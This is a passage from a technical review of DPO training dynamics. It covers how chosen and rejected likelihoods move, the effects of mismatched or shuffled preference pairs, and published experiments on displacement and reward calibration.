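| Pair 2, chosen | (−3, 0) | +3 |
| Pair 2, rejected | (0, −1) | −0.5 |

Even if neither pair is faulty, pair 1's rejected response rises by more than its chosen one, so the pair's margin falls by 1. On its own, pair 1 would have lowered its rejected response by 1 and widened its margin by 0.5. But pair 2 strongly raises its own chosen response, whose gradient points the same way as the gradients of both responses in pair 1. This adds 3 to pair 1's rejected response and only 1.5 to its chosen one.

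Pair 2's margin grows by 3.5, which more than makes up for the loss on pair 1. This is no accident, because multiplying each margin change by its pair weight and adding up gives

$$\sum_j w_j\, \Delta m_j = \Big|\sum_i w_i d_i\Big|^2 \ge 0.$$

Here the left side is ½ × (−1 + 3.5) = 1.25, which is also the squared length of the step. The sum is proportional to the first-order drop in the loss, so the inequality only restates that a small gradient descent step doesn't increase the loss. At the start all weights are equal, so the average margin over the training pairs can't fall either.

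Later in training the weights differ, and a step is no longer guaranteed to raise the unweighted average margin. Suppose one pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, while another has a margin of 2.2 and a weight of 0.1. If $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (-3,0)$, the step is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 along $d_1$. The first margin grows by 0.2 and the second shrinks by 0.6, so the average margin falls even though the step reduces the loss.

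Several ordinary features of training can break even the weighted guarantee:

- A large step can overshoot. The margin change includes a curvature term that grows with the square of the step size, and if that term is negative, a big enough step makes it dominate.
- Momentum carries earlier updates forward. Suppose pair 2 makes up one minibatch and pair 1 the next, and the optimiser keeps 90% of its previous update. Pair 1's margin then falls by 0.85 during its own step, instead of growing by 0.5.
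- Order matters without momentum as well. If pair 1 comes first and pair 2 second, pair 1 gains 0.5 and then loses 1.5.
- An extra term that rewards the chosen response's likelihood makes the chosen gradient count for more than the rejected one.
- Held-out pairs don't appear in the weighted sum at all. A validation pair with the same gradients as pair 1 would lose 1 from its margin in the joint step, and no training pair need show a matching loss.

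Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update. If the rescaling is positive and there is no momentum, the single-pair guarantee still holds, because each parameter still contributes a squared difference times a positive number. But the rescaling changes which responses rise, so the plain dot product is only a rough guide to a run that uses Adam.

Developers often add a likelihood term to prevent likelihood displacement, but the term also makes it easier for the rejected response's likelihood to rise. Yuan and colleagues generalise their formulas to a step $a\,g_w - b\,g_l$, where a likelihood term increases $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The rejected response's likelihood then rises when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $(b/a)\,|g_l|^2$, a lower threshold than without the term. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, both coefficients are 0.05. Adding 0.1 times the chosen log-likelihood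 to the objective raises $a$ to 0.15, three times $b$. For the displaced pair in the first table, with $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,0)$, the step becomes proportional to $3g_w - g_l = (1,0)$. In these units, the chosen log-likelihood rises by 1 and the rejected one by 2, so the added term stops the chosen likelihood from falling but makes the margin shrink, even with a single correct pair.

Weakening the rejected gradient shifts the balance in the same way. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) multiplies the rejected response's term by a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks towards 0 as that response becomes very unlikely. A gate of one third gives the same three-to-one ratio. In the paper's run on Pythia-410M, a small language model, the rejected responses did not become more likely on average. With one version of the gate, the chosen responses gained 1.17 in log-likelihood and the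 margin grew by 8.48, so the rejected ones must have fallen by about 7.3.

### How one example influences another

The batch formula treats each response as a single gradient. Ren and Sutherland look inside that gradient in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, where they ask how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses their method to study why models refuse harmless requests, gives the result for a single predicted token. After a step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities at another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

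$$-\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\; \mathcal{K}(x', x)\; \mathcal{G}(x, y).$$

The rightmost term, $\mathcal{G}$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for each possible token at $x$. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the raw scores at the two prompts depend on the same parameters, and so how much a training step on $x$ changes the scores at $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts that change into a change in log-probabilities, accounting for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

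If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, training on questions about spiders barely changes answers about Australia. With a large $\mathcal{K}$, an update on one pair can change the likelihood of another pair's responses, as in the two-pair example. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of decomposition for DPO, where $\mathcal{G}$ has one part for the chosen response and one for the rejected response.

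*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured interference between tasks, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, in two sizes of GPT-2. It compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred response alone, by taking the dot product between the update for one task and the average gradient feature of another. DPO interfered 11 to 35 times less, which the paper attributes to chosen and rejected gradients partly cancelling. This offers some reassurance about correct pairs, but a DPO feature is itself a difference between two gradients, so low interference mainly means that training on one task hardly changes the other's margins. The likelihoods of the individual responses could still move together by much more.

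Training on one response can also change the likelihood of other responses to the same prompt. Ren and Sutherland describe a *squeezing effect*, in which lowering the probability of an already very unlikely response moves probability towards the outputs that were already most likely. Mouiche and Bahi measured this effect in Pythia-410M under standard DPO. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of the chosen ones by 11.90, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model would hardly ever produce.

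Mis-joined pairs produce many easy negatives, such as "Six" as the rejected answer to a question about the capital of Australia. If the model's most likely answer is "Sydney", squeezing could in principle raise its likelihood, even though the original data rejected it.

A simple calculation suggests that this doesn't usually happen with one-word answers. Suppose the model has a separate score for each answer and starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "Canberra", 0.4 for "Sydney" and almost zero for "Six". The correct pair raises Canberra's score by one unit and lowers Sydney's by one, which changes Sydney's log-probability by −1 − (0.5 − 0.4) = −1.1. The mis-joined pair raises Canberra's score and lowers Six's instead. Sydney's log-probability then falls by only 0.5, because Canberra takes a larger share of the total probability. The mis-joined pair still helps, but less than half as much.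 Sydney's probability could rise only if the answers shared parameters or were longer.

### Re-pairing the same responses

The effect of cross-prompt pairs is easy to work out at the start of training, when all the weights are equal. Cai and colleagues write the gradient of the loss at that moment as

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(F^+ - F^-\big),$$

where $F^+$ is the average gradient of all the chosen responses and $F^-$ is the average gradient of all the rejected ones. They use the formula to compare sources of rejected responses. It also has a consequence for pairing, derived here: an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If someone shuffles the rejected responses among the chosen ones, and still scores each response under its own prompt, the gradient over the dataset stays exactly the same. That also makes it usable as a check on training code.

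The two-pair example confirms this. If the two rejected responses are exchanged, the differences become (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). Half their sum is still (−1, 0.5), and all four likelihoods change as before. In both cases the logged averages would rise by 2 for the chosen responses, 0.75 for the rejected ones and 1.25 for the margin. Only the individual margins differ, changing by −1 and 3.5 with the correct pairs and by 1.5 and 1 with the exchanged pairs. The chosen response would be ahead in 50% of the correct pairs and 100% of the exchanged pairs.

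More generally, the single-pair formulas hold for the averages, with $F^+$ and $F^-$ in place of $g_w$ and $g_l$. The average rejected likelihood rises on the first step if $F^+ \cdot F^-$ exceeds $|F^-|^2$, and the average margin can't fall. Shuffling the pairs changes neither result.

Pairing starts to matter once the margins move away from zero. For a small margin, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is about $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. A margin of 0.1 therefore reduces the weight by only 5%, so the effect of pairing is small at first. Write $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for a pair's two implicit rewards. Multiplying out the weight and the gradient difference leaves one part of the update that depends on which responses are partners:

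$$\tfrac14\big(\hat r_w\, g_l + \hat r_l\, g_w\big).$$

If a rejected response has become more likely, so that $\hat r_l$ is positive, its chosen partner gets a stronger upward push. If a chosen response has become more likely, its rejected partner gets a weaker downward push. With correct pairs, both responses answer the same prompt, but in a shuffled dataset the extra upward push goes to an answer to a different prompt.

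If the learning rate in the example is set so that the first step takes the correct margins to −0.2 and 0.7, and the gradients stay fixed, pair 1 then has a weight of 0.55 and pair 2 a weight of 0.33. Pair 1's larger weight slows the fall in its margin, which drops by only a further 0.09 on the second step, starts to recover on the seventh and eventually becomes positive. With the exchanged pairs, the weights after the first step are 0.43 and 0.45. The original margin of pair 1 falls by 0.18 on the second step and keeps falling on every later step, while its rejected answer keeps rising. The loss can't correct this because it no longer compares pair 1's original two answers, and the margins of both exchanged pairs keep growing.

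Shuffling can therefore turn a temporary rise in the likelihood of a rejected response into a lasting one. But if the exchanged pairs had been the correct ones, then by the same arithmetic, correct pairing would have produced the lasting rise and shuffling would have stopped it. Real gradients also change during training, so the example shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish how often it occurs.

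The identity applies only to the gradient over the whole dataset, or over a minibatch if the shuffling stays within that minibatch. Shuffling across minibatches changes which responses each minibatch combines. Correct pairs put both answers to a prompt into the same step, so the part their gradients share cancels immediately. After a shuffle across minibatches, these shared parts cancel only over a full pass through the data, which makes individual steps noisier. The identity does not apply to mis-joined pairs, because moving a response to another prompt changes its gradient, as with "Six" above.

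### When the two sides have different prompts

Shuffling leaves the good and bad answers with the same set of prompts. In unpaired data, the two sets of prompts often differ because the good answers may come from one source and the bad ones from another, and the harm can then begin with the first training step.

Suppose the data cover coding questions and casual chat. Let each answer's gradient have two parts, the first for features common to all answers to that kind of prompt, such as a code block with comments, and the second for quality. Good and bad coding answers have gradients of (4, 1) and (4, −1), and good and bad chat answers have gradients of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table gives the first-order change for each kind of answer after a step along $F^+ - F^-$.

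| Training data | Good code | Bad code | Good chat | Bad chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds of prompt on both sides, equally | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Chosen from coding, rejected from chat | +18 | +14 | +2 | −2 |
| Chosen from chat, rejected from coding | −14 | −18 | +2 | −2 |

With matched prompts, the common features appear equally in $F^+$ and $F^-$ and cancel, leaving only quality. In the second row they don't cancel, so the step raises the likelihood of bad coding answers almost as much as that of good ones. In the last row, the likelihood of good coding answers falls because every coding answer in the data is labelled "rejected". The margin between good and bad code grows by 4 in every row, so these problems would not show up in validation that measures only margins.

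The general form, again derived here, separates the two effects. Let $\bar g_w(x)$ and $\bar g_l(x)$ be the average gradients of good and bad answers to prompt $x$. If $P_w$ is the distribution of prompts on the chosen side and $P_l$ the distribution on the rejected side, then

$$F^+ - F^- = \mathbb{E}_{P_w}\big[\bar g_w(x) - \bar g_l(x)\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_w}\big[\bar g_l(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P_l}\big[\bar g_l(x)\big]\Big).$$

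The first term is what correct pairs would have given on the prompts of the chosen responses. The second comes only from the difference between the two prompt distributions, and it is zero when $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the same. Pairing the rows differently cannot remove it, because that changes neither distribution.

How much harm the second term does depends on who wrote the responses. Cai and colleagues note that if the reference model generates answers to a prompt at random, the gradients of those answers average to zero. This is because probabilities sum to one, so a model can't make all of its own typical answers more likely at once. If the reference model writes two answers to each prompt and a judge labels one as chosen, the average chosen and rejected gradients for that prompt must be exact opposites, so they can't share a component like the 4 in the example. Using different prompts for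 the chosen and rejected responses would still change which prompts the model learns about quality from, but it would not make whole categories of answers more or less likely.

Responses from another model or from people lack this protection. Good and bad responses from these sources can differ from the reference model's style in the same way, and the common push this creates is harmless only if the chosen and rejected responses contain it equally. On-policy data are therefore safer when the prompts differ, at least at the first step. Filtering can undo this. If a developer keeps only long answers, for example, those answers are no longer a random sample from the model.

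### A rise that remains when training has finished

The single-pair and batch results describe small steps, but further training doesn't always repair a margin that shrank along the way. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of this by examining the model that minimises the DPO loss, regardless of how training reaches it.

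The example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second response is the best. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability 0.33. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, so the model cannot make both more likely than the third.

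The labels are correct in the sense that they come from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true rewards, although a worse response sometimes wins. The uneven number of comparisons per pair distorts the result. The data contain 50 comparisons between the first and third responses, but only 5 for each of the other two pairs. With $\beta = 1$, which reproduces the published figures, the best fit is $\theta = 0.40$.

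| Comparison | Number | True chance that the first-named wins | Chance under the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1 against 3 | 50 | 73% | 60% |
| Response 2 against 1 | 5 | 73% | 31% |
| Response 2 against 3 | 5 | 88% | 40% |

The likelihood of the first response rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and that of the second falls to 0.21. In most comparisons between these two, the second is chosen and the first rejected. The margin in those comparisons ends at −0.8, because the rejected response has gained likelihood and the chosen one has lost it. The expected reward also drops, from 1.0 to 0.895. But the average margin over all the comparisons is still positive, at about 0.1, because the 50 comparisons with the third response dominate the average.

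Both responses in every comparison answer the same prompt, so mismatched pairs do not cause the result. Two other pairwise losses that Gopalan and colleagues tried, IPO and DPOP, also left the second response the least likely of the three, though the shift was smaller. When they used 10 comparisons of each kind instead, DPO gave the second response a probability of 0.48 and the expected reward rose to 1.17.

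A large language model has billions of parameters and can adjust its probabilities much more freely than the model in this example. But it still can't change them all independently, because it has far more possible responses than parameters. If the margin on a correctly paired subset shrinks while the overall loss improves, the example suggests checking how often each kind of response appears in the data. The margin on a few pairs can shrink because many other pairs push shared parameters in the opposite direction.

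## Likelihood curves recorded during training

In training runs on correctly paired data, researchers have recorded the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses falling together, rising together and moving apart. The direction varies with the model, the loss and the selection of pairs. Curves for the training pairs also reflect whatever the model has memorised about them, so measuring only what carries over to new examples requires held-out pairs.

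### Both likelihoods fall

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement". In their simplest experiment, the model is given a statement and answers in one token whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They did this ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest drop in the probability of the preferred answer.

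| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Notable gains elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

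Training a model to prefer "Yes" over "No" made "Yes" less likely, but this was mostly harmless because the tokens that became more likely were the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" was more harmful because it made the opposite answer, "Yes", more likely. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, because models that hadn't been fine-tuned first gave similar results.

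These drops don't contradict the textbook result that Yuan and colleagues derive for one-token answers, because their proof assumes that only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues also let the hidden state change, which all possible answers share. Each training step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, and this raises the logit of any token whose output vector points the same way.

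Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how ordinary it is as a reply. Let "Never" be (2, 0), "No" be (1, 1) and "Yes" be (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the three vectors is −2 for "Never", 0 for "No" and 2 for "Yes", so the step raises the score of "Yes" most. If "Yes" starts out more likely than "Never", "No" loses probability even though it is the chosen answer.

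For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how far the chosen likelihood will fall. Add up the model's hidden states over all the tokens of the chosen response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. The score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - |H_w|^2.$$

This has the same form as the fall in the chosen likelihood under gradient entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients. To test it, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles. They trained a separate model on each subset and measured the likelihood of that subset's chosen responses. The higher the score, the more the chosen likelihood fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The chosen curve can therefore go up or down depending on which pairs a developer takes from one dataset.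 Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the result.

In the most worrying case, Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. They always ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

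No pair in these data ranked compliance above refusal. But for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so the two were similar, like "No" and "Never". Training lowered the likelihood of the preferred refusals and shifted probability to answers that complied. Pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect when the researchers trained on them alone. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate by more than adding a supervised loss term did. If anything, the responses in the harmful pairs here were too similar, whereas those in a mis-joined pair usually have little in common.

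*Rethinking DPO* trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for much longer, running 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback at a high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under DPO, the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected one more sharply, and probability moved to other responses. So many passes over so few examples reveal little about an ordinary run, but they show the effect of continuing to minimise the loss. DPO can drive its loss towards zero by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one.

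The remedy in *Rethinking DPO*, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

The mixture can't drop below $(1 - \lambda)$ times the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. For a single pair, this also limits how far the chosen probability can fall. If the loss never rises above its starting value, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)$ never drops below its starting value, so the chosen probability stays above $(1 - \lambda)$ times its reference value and can at most halve when $\lambda = 0.5$. In the 100-epoch experiment, bounded DPO raised the chosen likelihood and lowered the rejected one.

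Falling likelihoods don't necessarily mean a worse model. In the main experiments of *Rethinking DPO*, with one run per method, the score on an instruction-following test was 23.0 after supervised training, 25.3 after DPO and 27.2 after bounded DPO. If the likelihoods fell there too, DPO still improved the score. Razin and colleagues also suspect that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following.

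### Both likelihoods rise

The clearest examples of rising curves come from Yuan and colleagues, who ran DPO on TL;DR, a dataset in which each pair consists of two summaries of the same Reddit post. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for about 5,000 steps and plotted the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries in held-out pairs. Both averages rose overall for Mistral, especially towards the end, and fell for Llama, while the margin between them grew for both models.

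The two runs used the same pairs, the same $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and neither model had supervised fine-tuning on summaries first. The likelihood of the rejected responses still rose in one run and fell in the other, so a rise does not by itself show that the pairs are mismatched.

The movements were modest, with Mistral's average log-probabilities staying roughly between −150 and −125 and Llama's between −120 and −105. A shift of 25 in log-probability changes the implicit reward by only 2.5 at this $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues found similar patterns with four models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Gemma-2-9B, on TL;DR and UltraFeedback.

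Their account of the Mistral run isn't entirely consistent. In the caption of the main plot, they describe both averages as rising, but when they compare nine losses on the same model, they write that DPO tends to lower both. A curve that dips early and recovers later might fit both descriptions. Still, the discrepancy makes the run weaker evidence than the caption alone suggests.

Supervised training on only the chosen responses is a useful baseline for these curves, and it usually makes the rejected responses more likely too. The supervised loss includes only the tokens of the chosen response, so a training step moves the parameters along $g_w$, and the rejected log-likelihood changes in proportion to $g_w \cdot g_l$.

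On the TL;DR data, this dot product is large. Yuan and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by both lengths, and it was roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for both models. At 0.8, with gradients of equal length, the rejected summary gains 80% as much log-likelihood as the chosen one without appearing in the training data. The similarity is high because both summarise the same post in much the same style, so most of what the model learns from one applies to the other. ORPO, a preference-training method from 2024, adds a penalty on the rejected response to supervised training, partly to counter this rise in its likelihood.

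A pairwise loss becomes supervised training when it stops pushing down the likelihood of the rejected response but keeps pushing up that of the chosen one. SLiC-HF, one of the nine losses in the comparison, does this by design. It adds a constant reward for the chosen likelihood to a term that stops contributing once the margin passes a threshold. With the settings of Yuan and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses get weights of 2 and 1 below the threshold, and 1 and 0 above it.

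DPO with an added likelihood term moves in the same direction more gradually. *Rethinking DPO* notes that with $\beta = 0.1$ and a likelihood term of weight 1, the likelihood term's gradient on the chosen response is at least ten times as large as DPO's. This ratio grows as the pair weight shrinks.

But a strong likelihood term doesn't always leave the rejected responses more likely. In the 100-epoch experiment, this combination pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and that of the rejected ones towards zero. When one response has nearly all the probability, almost none is left for any other, so shared features can't keep raising the probability of the rejected responses once the model has memorised the chosen ones.

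In plain DPO, the same weight multiplies the update that raises the chosen response and the update that lowers the rejected one. Both shrink together as the margin grows, so a larger margin alone doesn't turn DPO into supervised training. DPO behaves like supervised training only if the rejected response is irrelevant to the prompt, which can happen when a prompt is mistakenly paired with a response to a different question. For example, if the prompt asks for Australia's capital and the rejected answer is "Six", raising the likelihood of "Canberra" may also raise that of "Sydney" if the two answers have similar enough gradients.

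### When the two curves separate

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a general account of when the chosen likelihood holds steady or rises while the rejected likelihood falls. They use the same update step as Yuan and colleagues, $d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l$, in which the loss determines only $d_w$ and $d_l$, the weights on the chosen and rejected gradients.

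Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and suppose it is positive. Under their equations, the chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{d_w\,|g_w|}{d_l\,|g_l|} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Chen and colleagues call their condition for this behaviour the *disentanglement band*. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar. At a similarity of 0.8, it runs from 0.8 to 1.25.

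In DPO, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are always equal, so at a similarity of 0.8 the direction of each likelihood depends only on the relative lengths of the two gradients. The chosen likelihood rises while the rejected one falls only if neither gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the other. Both likelihoods fall if the rejected gradient exceeds that ratio, and both rise if the chosen gradient does. A fairly small difference in gradient lengths between Mistral and Llama could therefore have sent the two models' curves in opposite directions. The direction can also vary between runs on the same model, as Chen and colleagues show both likelihoods falling in a DPO run on Mistral-7B.

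They compare that run with one that uses DIL-BCE, a loss with a separate logistic term for each response. The margin grew under both losses, but DIL-BCE lowered the likelihood of the rejected response without the drop in the chosen response's likelihood seen under DPO. The weights in DIL-BCE explain the difference. In the table below, "log-ratio" is the change in a response's log-likelihood relative to the reference model.

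| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | $d_w$ in DIL-BCE | $d_l$ in DIL-BCE | $d_w / d_l$ in DIL-BCE | $d_w / d_l$ in DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1 |

If both responses have become less likely, DIL-BCE puts much more weight on raising the chosen one, which tends to bring both back up. If both have become more likely, it puts much more weight on lowering the rejected one. DPO lacks this correction because its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 1 in both cases. The first row also explains why the curves may separate only after an early stage, as Chen and colleagues observe. Both losses start with equal weights on the two responses, so at first DPO and DIL-BCE move each likelihood in the same direction.

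Developers can also adjust the weights without changing the loss. Chen and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which rescales the chosen and rejected gradients during training to bring their ratio into the range. This often separated the chosen and rejected curves, and performance on later tests improved in several settings. Yuan and colleagues suggest a simpler version that divides each gradient by its own length. The ratio is then exactly 1, which is within the range for any similarity, so a small step on a single pair can't move both likelihoods in the same direction.

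When Yuan and colleagues ran all nine losses on TL;DR, only SPPO, which sets a separate target for each response, showed a clear overall trend of chosen likelihoods rising and rejected likelihoods falling. Even with SPPO, the two likelihoods rose and fell together from one measurement to the next. The rejected likelihood can therefore rise over a short stretch of training in a run that lowers it overall.

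### The rejected likelihood rises while the margin shrinks

The margin grew in all the DPO runs above, but the definitions used in this literature mostly exclude runs in which it shrinks. Chen and colleagues sort training into three "pathways", and the margin grows in all of them. Razin and colleagues count displacement only if the loss has gone down. A run in which the average training margin turns negative ends with a higher loss than it started with, and a developer would probably treat it as a bug and fix it instead of publishing it. The lack of examples in these papers is therefore weak evidence that shrinking margins are rare.

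Supervised training suggests one way the likelihood of rejected responses could rise. The table compares a DPO step on a correct pair with a step on the chosen response alone. It assumes that the chosen gradient has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the rejected gradient, and it leaves out the learning rate and the pair weight.

| Length of the rejected gradient | Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin, in log-likelihood |
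| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | DPO | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 1 | Chosen response only | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 1.5 | DPO | −0.2 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 1.5 | Chosen response only | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the likelihood of the rejected response rises more than that of the chosen one, even though the model trains only on the chosen one. The third row has the same gradients and shows ordinary likelihood displacement. So the pairs most prone to displacement under DPO are also the ones whose margin shrinks when training no longer pushes down the rejected response.

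Such pairs are probably common. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient. Responses with more tokens also tend to have larger gradients, because their log-likelihoods sum over more terms. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most prone to displacement, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

Some modified losses can also fall while the margin shrinks on a single correct pair. Suppose that, under bounded DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$, the rejected response becomes three times as likely and the chosen one 2.1 times as likely. The loss replaces the rejected probability with a mixture, which only doubles because half of it is the fixed reference probability. The ratio in the loss therefore rises by a factor of 1.05 and the loss drops slightly, but the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one falls by 30%. The experiments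 in *Rethinking DPO* did not show this, since the rejected likelihood fell.

For mis-joined pairs, the last row of the table describes the original rejected answer if the stray response's gradient doesn't overlap with that of either original response. The trainer's rejected curve tracks the stray response instead of that answer, and the loss pushes the stray response's likelihood down directly. With a stray gradient of length 1, the logged chosen likelihood would rise by 1.0 and the logged rejected likelihood would fall by 1.0, as expected in a normal run. The original rejected answer's likelihood would rise by 1.2, but only a correctly paired validation set would show this.

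## Experiments that change how the pairs are made

A direct test of mismatched pairs would train the same model twice with the same loss, changing only which responses go with which prompts. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, come close to this by shuffling some of the prompts in a control run. Other experiments keep the prompt fixed and vary how closely the two responses resemble each other, or how much history two actions share.

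### Shuffled prompts

Some failed answers would have been right for a slightly different prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for two bullet points and the model writes three. Wang and colleagues have the model correct such an answer, with hints from a stronger model, and then build two pairs from the same two answers:

- The *forward pair* keeps the original prompt. The corrected answer is chosen and the failed one rejected.
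- The *reverse pair* has a new prompt, written by the stronger model, that asks for three bullet points. The failed answer is now chosen and the corrected one rejected.

The labels in a reverse pair are correct for its prompt, unlike those in a reversed pair. In a blind audit of 200 held-out examples, a majority of human judges agreed with the reverse label on 99% of the examples.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with ordinary DPO on 1,443 forward pairs and 282 reverse pairs. For the control, they kept the responses and labels of the reverse pairs but shuffled the new prompts among them. The three-bullet answer might then be labelled as preferred to its two-bullet correction for a prompt that requests an essay in Ukrainian. The shuffle therefore produces mis-joined pairs, in which neither response fits the prompt, and these make up 16% of the training data.

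The table gives scores on three tests of instruction-following after 100 training steps. Multi-IF covers conversations of three turns in eight languages.

| Measure | Before DPO | Forward pairs only | With shuffled reverse pairs | With matched reverse pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
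| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| Reward margin | – | 10.71 | 6.71 | 4.33 |

The shuffled data did worse than the matched data on every test, but better than forward pairs alone on every test except IFBench. A plausible reason is that the shuffled pairs still mark the failed answer as preferred over the corrected one, whatever the prompt. This counteracts the forward pairs, which train the model to prefer the corrected answer and seem to have made it apply that preference too broadly.

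Some of these differences may be noise. The researchers repeated the forward and matched runs with three random seeds and measured IFEval again. The repeated matched runs scored 88.1, 89.0 and 89.5, all below the 90.3 in the table, and the shuffled run's 88.3 falls within the range of those three scores.

They also tested whether the model had learnt which answer is better for each prompt. For 146 held-out pairs of answers, they checked the sign of the average per-token margin under both the original prompt and the new one.

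| Training data | Correct ranking, original prompts | Correct ranking, new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs, 282 of them duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs plus 282 pairs with mechanically altered constraints | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Forward pairs plus 282 matched reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

Wang and colleagues don't report ranking accuracy for the shuffled run, so their instruction-following scores are the only evidence of what the shuffle did. The duplicated pairs do rule out that the matched pairs helped only by adding data.

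The 6.8% is relevant to rising rejected likelihoods even though no mismatched pair was involved. After training on forward pairs alone, the average margin under the new prompts was −0.349 per token. The rejected answers had become more likely relative to the chosen ones because the effect of training under the original prompts carried over to the new ones. The probe gives only margins, so the rejected answers may have become more likely in absolute terms or only lost less likelihood than the chosen ones.

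### Light revisions and fresh answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, vary how similar the two answers to a prompt are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they want to improve, answers 32,000 prompts, and its answer is always the rejected one. In their method, CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo lightly revises that answer to produce the chosen response. In the Stronger Preferred ablation, GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen response from scratch.

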